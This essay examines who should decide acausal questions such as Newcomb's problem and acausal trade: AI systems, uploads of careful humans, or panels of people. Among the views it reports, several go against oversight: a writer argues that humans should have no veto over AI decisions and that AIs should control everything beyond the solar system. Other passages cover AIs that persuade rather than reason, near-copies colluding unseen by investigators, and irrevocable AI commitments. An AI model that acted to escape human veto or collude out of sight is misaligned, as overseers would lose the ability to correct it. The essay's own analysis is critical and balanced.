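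A model that had found a better argument for one-boxing should also be able to write it down. Two-boxing philosophers could read it alongside the best published arguments, without knowing which one the model wrote, and say which persuaded them most. If they picked the model's argument, that would be hard to explain as imitation, though picking another wouldn't prove that the model had no good reasons, because the philosophers might be stubborn.

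The question of where verdicts come from also applies to human specialists. Most of them two-box in Newcomb's problem, but that majority would be more persuasive if students of one-boxers became two-boxers as often as students of two-boxers do.

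## Whose judgment should acausal decisions be left to?

The choice of judge can decide the answer to Newcomb's problem, and it could matter much more with acausal trade. A civilisation might devote a large share of its resources to partners that don't exist, or turn down exchanges that would have multiplied what it achieved. Some writers would leave such decisions to AIs and some to careful humans or copies of them, while others think neither is ready yet.

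### The case for AIs

Bentham's Bulldog expects well-built AIs to have better character than people and to be more intelligent and faster. Developers can aim for honesty and compassion when they train an AI, while human evolution was not directed at either trait. A superintelligent AI could also answer the factual questions that good decisions depend on, and do so in time even if technology were changing faster than people could deliberate.

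Intelligence is the advantage that carries over best to acausal questions. Estimating Δ, the strength of the link between our choices and a distant civilisation's, requires knowing how often such civilisations arise, what they tend to want and how they reason. An AI that knew far more physics, biology and game theory than we do would make better guesses about these things. Good character helps less, because the dispute between causalists and evidentialists isn't about how kind to be.

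Bentham's Bulldog opposes letting the AI advise while humans keep a veto, arguing that giving a rank amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve Carlsen's chess. He accepts a period of joint decisions first, like the years when a person working with a chess program could beat a stronger program. But he thinks people would reject an AI's advice where they needed it most, since the errors they haven't yet corrected tend to be the ones they least want to correct. He expects them to ignore its advice about the suffering of wild animals, and if they did, they would be unlikely to act on its advice about strangers in another universe.

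In the chess comparison, we know Carlsen is better than the amateur because he wins, and we know he is trying to win. Acausal decisions lack an agreed test of skill like this, because one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what winning shows. A veto is useful when you doubt the player's skill or suspect that he has some other goal, so the argument depends on whether anyone could tell that an AI was skilled at these decisions and had the intended goal.

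In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog tries to show how AI systems could do philosophy well. He ranks current models below philosophy PhD students and above most undergraduates, and gives roughly 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He points out that solving Newcomb's problem doesn't require a laboratory, so progress could be quick once AIs were good enough. He also notes that people can do some philosophy even though evolution never selected our ancestors for it, so the ability may come with general intelligence. He describes two ways to make AIs more likely to develop it.

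One option is to improve AIs' philosophical reasoning over successive generations. Philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, regardless of their conclusions, and developers would use the grades to improve them. The improved AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Cooper and Oesterheld's rated arguments could serve as a starting point.

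Later generations of AI are harder to trust. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, the research group that published both essays, doubts that this repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of picking up a mistaken standard that no later generation notices. After ten generations, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Another worry raised in the interview is that people would select against conclusions that seem weird to them. Acausal trade is a very weird conclusion, so human graders could easily train AIs to dismiss it before anyone knew whether the arguments for it were good.

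In the other method, which comes from Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. For example, one might give more weight to general principles and another to intuitions about cases. The developers would see which AI did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, science and forecasting, and then trust that AI on questions whose answers can't be checked.

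Forecasting is a good test of many intellectual habits, but it can't directly test a decision theory, because a causalist and an evidentialist can make identical forecasts. One style of reasoning might still do better in forecasting contests and also lead people towards a particular theory. Someone would then have to argue that what works for predicting events also works for choosing a decision theory. Bentham's Bulldog concedes a similar gap in ethics, where reaching the right view may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

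### Careful humans, and copies of them

*Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), a post by Wei Dai, describes an acquaintance who would leave philosophy to people. The acquaintance expects the first advanced AI to gain a big lead over its rivals. He thinks that if this AI is aligned, it can quickly work out how to upload human minds (run them as software) and then defer to the uploads on philosophical questions.

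With uploads, an AI could test what an idealised deliberator would conclude instead of guessing. To find out what you would think about Newcomb's problem after a thousand years, it could run a copy of you for a thousand years and ask the copy. The copy would start with your values and your idea of a good argument, so the designer wouldn't need to write down either.

But the designer would still have to choose whom to copy. That choice might fall to whoever was close to the leading AI company when the technology arrived, and competition might have rewarded people for holding useful or popular views, whatever their merits. Copies are also easy to abuse. An operator who didn't like an upload's answer could restore an earlier version, change its reading list and ask again. If each run had a 10% chance of giving the answer the operator wanted, 20 runs would produce it at least once about 88% of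 the time.

One could instead give ordinary people more time. Toby Ord, the philosopher who proposed a "long reflection" before humanity does anything irreversible, defends this in his replies to Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026). He is encouraged by three thousand years of moral progress, much of it made by tiny, disconnected groups of thinkers. Ideally, he would give people thousands of years more, helped by narrow tools such as theorem provers. He calculates that they could take up to millions of years without losing an appreciable share of the future.

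Another reply to the same post explains why such progress may need many different people. People often correct each other's mistakes because they have different blind spots. The writer worries that if people leave much of their thinking to AIs, a few prolific and rather uniform systems will dominate the discussion, as a million copies of one careful philosopher also could.

Dai himself thinks more time is not enough. In his view, people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad. They compete for status while believing they are discussing morality, and flattery or a plausible philosophical argument can easily lead them astray. He therefore considers them unsafe both as overseers of powerful AIs and as models for AIs to imitate. He hopes people will slowly correct these flaws before they build such systems, as they have somehow corrected other flaws.

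### Can anyone certify a good philosopher?

Dai came to this position through decision theory. After failing to solve it, he asked where decision theories come from and concluded that philosophers produce them using methods nobody understands. The study of those methods is called metaphilosophy. If we don't know what makes philosophical reasoning good, we can't be sure that an AI has learned to do it, or that the people examining the AI can do it.

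Developers get little reliable feedback on philosophy, so they could end up with an AI that persuades people very well but reasons about philosophy only moderately well. Its examiners would find it hard to tell its persuasiveness from good reasoning.

One commenter on Dai's 2023 post doubts that there is anything to solve. He suggests that perhaps no way of doing philosophy is correct, and people just improvise from their upbringing and instincts. He says he has learned more from building a company and finding out where he was wrong. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had resolved that way. It is hard to see how anyone could learn from running a company whether to cooperate with a copy of themselves. Another reply argues that if there is no correct method for a smarter agent to discover, people have even more reason to decide which methods they endorse before they delegate anything.

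The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a non-natural science, like mathematics or computer science, according to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*. If he is right, people might not need a special theory of philosophy before trusting AIs to do it, just as mathematicians never waited for an agreed philosophy of mathematics. But philosophers usually can't settle a dispute by checking a proof, as mathematicians can.

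In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith separates two things a certificate might cover, capability and disposition. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire the capability anyway, and thinks disposition is the main problem. An AI may know how people would want it to extend an idea to a new case and still extend it differently. Some good philosophical habits may be peculiar to human beings, so an alien could reason flawlessly and still not reach the conclusions we would endorse.

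On this view, the examiner's task is a little easier because researchers can partly observe how people reason on reflection. But different people may endorse different ways of reflecting. For example, an AI that faithfully extended a causalist's ideas would do a bad job of extending an evidentialist's.

Carlsmith also rejects the demand to solve philosophy first, or even to know in advance what solving it would look like. He says people have never known the whole path and need only take the next few steps well. He lists decision theory among the subjects where a wrong approach could be catastrophic if AIs came into conflict or had to negotiate. But he would begin with AIs that follow instructions and don't seize power, and use their help with the harder questions.

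That seems the better policy for ordinary research. Dai's doubt is a much stronger objection to letting an AI make an irreversible acausal commitment, because there may be no later chance to correct a mistake. The doubt also applies to every human judge, as Dai intends, and Ord isn't sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" a meaningful claim. If no examiner could ever pass the test, it wouldn't help us choose between judges.

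### Why waiting isn't neutral

Chi Nguyen, Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld argue that people can't simply leave acausal decisions to wiser successors. Their argument predates the 2026 test scores, and one premise was that AI systems were bad at decision-theoretic reasoning. They feared that such systems might face acausal decisions early and lean towards CDT for poor reasons. Developers often train AIs in games that reward CDT-like behaviour, ordinary game theory assumes it, and a company might choose CDT deliberately to make its systems easier to control.

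They also expected early leanings to last. A CDT agent that rewrites itself becomes Son-of-CDT and then sees no reason to change further. Early AIs could also shape people's views, because most people know little about decision theory and can question a chatbot far more easily than an expert. Those people might then choose how to train the next generation of AIs.

The premise about incompetence is now mostly out of date, since the best models answer nearly all the capability questions in the team's benchmark correctly. A narrower version still holds, because they are worse at judging arguments and may still be poor at estimating Δ for a stranger. The fear of CDT also looks less pressing because the strongest models' answers favour FDT, although the Kimi experiment showed that training can move a model away from FDT.

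The argument about early leanings applies to any theory, and a causalist could now use nearly all of it to object to early leanings towards FDT. If today's models absorbed their view from internet forums, and millions of people absorb it from the models, a future majority for one-boxing will be very weak evidence that one-boxing is right.

The remedy raises the same difficulty. The three researchers planned to write training material on decision theory and to advise AI companies. They say they want people in the future to choose a decision theory after a lot of careful reasoning, but they are also more worried about CDT than about its rivals. The material would support that reasoning if it taught models to state each side's best argument, but if it merely made CDT less popular, it would settle the question too early. It would therefore be wise to let committed defenders of CDT edit it.

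Rivals may also add pressure. According to *The Commitment Races problem*, the advantage of committing first gives agents a strong incentive to become updateless as soon as possible, which is like making many commitments at once. But they would be making those commitments before thinking through the consequences.

Suppose Alice fears a ruinous conflict with Bob, so she commits to accepting any offer above 20% of what they are dividing. She later thinks of a policy that would have discouraged low offers without much risk of conflict, but by then Bob is relying on her promise. She might have done better to commit to whatever a wiser version of herself would have chosen, but then she would have had to define "wiser". An AI that defined it by its present way of assigning probabilities would be stuck with that method even after finding a better one.

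Putting off acausal decisions until a better judge is available may do less harm than it seems. Every civilisation presumably starts out not knowing what distant civilisations expect of it, and those civilisations would gain nothing from rules that nobody could discover in time. A sensible partner might therefore make allowances for beginners. This hope is reasonable, but it relies on a guess about how aliens think, and we want a better judge because we have a poor record at such guesses.

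### What a majority is worth

If we can't find one judge to trust, we might ask many and follow the majority. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this helps. He assumed that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that the judges make their errors independently and are all equally likely to be right. If each judge is right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them.

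| Judges | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 judge, right 60% of the time | 60% |
| 9 independent judges, each right 60% of the time | 73% |
| 101 independent judges, each right 60% of the time | 98% |
| 101 copies that always agree, each right 60% of the time | 60% |
| 101 independent judges, each right 40% of the time | 2% |

With 101 independent judges, we expect about 61 correct votes, typically varying by about five either way, so the correct side seldom falls below the 51 votes it needs. If the judges are copies that always agree, their 101 votes reflect a single judgement, and the majority is right no more often than one copy would be.

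Most real groups lie somewhere in between. Let ρ be the correlation between any two judges, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always agree. By a standard formula from survey statistics, n judges reduce chance variation only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is just 0.1, 101 judges are worth 101/11, or about nine, and the majority is right roughly 73% of the time. Adding more judges hardly helps, because even an infinite number would be worth only ten.

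The models' unanimity is hard to weigh because they may not have reached their view independently. If nine of them had reached one-boxing independently, and each had a 60% chance of being right, their agreement would multiply the odds in its favour by 1.5^9, or about 38. If they had all taken the view from the same text, their agreement would multiply the odds by only 1.5. The right figure lies somewhere between these, but nobody knows where. Bentham's Bulldog suggests requiring the leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan before governments hand over power, so that no company can impose its own values. That would help against a company with a selfish plan, but it would do little about a mistake that all the companies' models had learned from the same forum.

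A designer could make copies more useful by giving them different educations. Some would study under causalists, some under evidentialists, and some would read no decision theory until they had practised on other problems. They would still share a temperament, so people who differed to begin with would make a better jury. But the copies would be better for finding out how much education matters, since they would otherwise be the same.

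The bottom row of the table gives a reason to doubt the 60%. A causalist may think that the average AI is right about Newcomb's problem 10% of the time, and on that view a larger jury of AIs is more likely to get it wrong. We can't measure the judges' accuracy without already knowing the right answer.

If there is no correct answer, no judge can be more accurate than another. A majority verdict then shows only what this group favours after reflection. A designer might still follow it because it was a fair way to choose. Whose views the judges represented would then matter much more than whether their errors were independent.

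### How the candidates compare

| | Decision theorists | Copies of careful people | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the arguments | Excellent | As good as the originals', with time to learn more | Excellent, but weaker at judging them |
| Consistency | Often good in one person, poor across the group | Good at first, but copies may drift apart | Improving, but separate instances still contradict one another |
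| Independence of errors | Partial, because of shared teachers and reading | Very low for one person's copies, better for many people's | Probably low, because of shared training text |
| Openness to manipulation | Ordinary human weaknesses | High if an operator can restart them | High, because developers can retrain them |
| Values | Their own | The originals' | Whatever their training produced |

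How much each of these qualities matters depends on the question. When everyone agrees what counts as a correct answer, a judge needs almost nothing but knowledge and care, and a designer should ask an AI and have a second expert check its answer. For attitude questions, the qualities in the last three rows matter more.

If choosing a decision theory is partly a matter of which principles a person finds compelling, the choice belongs to the people whose resources are at stake. A trade with another civilisation could use resources that would otherwise go to everybody's descendants, and decision theorists are a tiny and unusual sample of the people affected. Values would be irrelevant to the choice if one theory were correct in the way that a theorem is, since a decision theory is supposed to work whatever you want.

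Manipulation is the hardest of the five to assess. Carlsmith points out that an advanced AI may be able to predict how people's answer to a question will change depending on how it explains the question. It then can't find out what they think just by asking. It has to choose an explanation, and in effect that chooses the answer, even if it sincerely wants to leave the decision to them.

### Dividing the work

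Since AIs are best at capability questions, they could find, check and improve the arguments. Varied groups of people could decide the attitude questions, which only their own judgement can settle.

It might fail because there are too many arguments. If every argument has three serious objections, every objection has three serious replies, and so on, the tenth level alone contains 3^10, or 59,049, arguments. No panel could read them all, so an AI would have to choose which ones to show, and Carlsmith's problem would return.

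A designer could train one AI to make the best case for each theory, let these advocates choose their own arguments, and have separate panels hear them in different orders. Suppose 70% favoured one-boxing when the evidentialist spoke first, and 40% when the causalist did. The designer would know that neither figure was a considered verdict. If the figures were 62% and 60%, the designer could at least rule out a large order effect. But an AI that privately favoured FDT might argue poorly for CDT, and giving every theory equal time could make a weak one look stronger than it is.

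The division between checking and deciding also breaks down over Δ. Suppose the panels have settled on EDT, and the AI is considering a trade that costs 1 unit and brings 4 units if the partner reciprocates. Under EDT, it should accept if Δ is above 0.25. The AI estimates Δ at 0.21 and declines, but it would have accepted at 0.30. That estimate depends on contested matters, such as how to reason about your own place among many possible civilisations, and no experiment will correct it. The AI has therefore made the decision, although it appears only to have supplied a number. The panels would have to approve its methods of estimation too, and most people would find those harder to judge than Newcomb's problem.

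Bentham's Bulldog instead proposes dividing control by distance, with people keeping the solar system and AIs deciding what to do with everything beyond it. He thinks most people would be content with this because they care much more about what happens nearby. The arrangement would leave nearly all decisions about acausal trade to AIs, since most of the resources available to trade are outside the solar system.

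His other safeguard is to have independent investigators check that the AIs aren't colluding. Investigators would look for messages, but near copies can cooperate without sending any. Checkers with different training, and preferably different decision theories, would be safer.

Forethought also interviewed Dai, partly about whether a good future needs philosophical agreement or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Institutions can probably do a good deal for acausal questions by keeping several views under consideration, stopping a company from retraining the judges halfway through, and publishing how the panels divided. They can't make a divided panel agree, so they also need a rule for what the AI should do while the disagreement lasts.

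### Acting only where the theories agree

The most cautious rule would let the AI act on an acausal consideration only if CDT, EDT and FDT all recommended it. This permits more than one might expect, including building an AI that one-boxes when the prediction is made after it is built and that cooperates with copies made of it later. The rule could also permit studying the subject and not wasting resources that might be useful later.

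But the rule fails for trade with civilisations we can't affect. Every such trade is a pure loss according to CDT, so requiring unanimity always rules out all of them. An AI that followed the rule for ever would behave exactly like a causalist in these cases, even though its designers might believe they had left the question open.

Weighing the theories by their probability avoids the veto. Suppose the AI gives EDT a probability of x, and the rest to CDT. If a trade costs c and would bring b should the partner cooperate, EDT values it at Δb − c and CDT at −c. If a unit of value counts the same under both theories, the AI should accept when

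xΔb > c.

With x at 10% and Δ at 1%, the benefit must be more than 1,000 times the cost. But there may be no limit to the benefits that an imagined civilisation could provide, so an AI using this rule could justify almost any sacrifice by thinking of a large enough reward. A designer could cap the total it may use for such trades at, say, 1% of its resources. The figure would be arbitrary, but the AI would still have the other 99% if the whole idea turned out to be a mistake.

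Another possibility is to divide the resources among decision theories without settling which is correct. For ethics, Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise: a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to the number of people who would accept it on reflection. A parliament of decision theories could go further and divide the budget. If half of people favoured CDT on reflection, 30% EDT and 20% FDT, the evidentialists could use their 30% for acausal trade while the causalists spent their half locally.

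Giving each theory a share of the budget works for generosity, because people can give any amount, but it works much less well for threats. In XOR blackmail, EDT recommends paying and the other two theories recommend refusing. A blackmailer who knew how the parliament worked would approach the evidentialists, who would pay from their share. Giving more theories their own budgets creates more weaknesses to exploit. The members would need a common policy on threats, which would again require them to choose a decision theory together.

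Finally, Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handover to be reversible, through something like a constitutional convention that could return power to people. Reversibility is an obvious advantage for most decisions, but it has a drawback in acausal trade, because a partner who can predict us can also predict whether we will change our minds. If people were likely to cancel 40% of the deals their AI made, the partner could count on only 60% of what the AI had promised, and might offer less in return. The AI could get better terms by making its promises irrevocable, but a designer who isn't sure of the AI's judgment should probably keep its decisions reversible and accept the worse terms.
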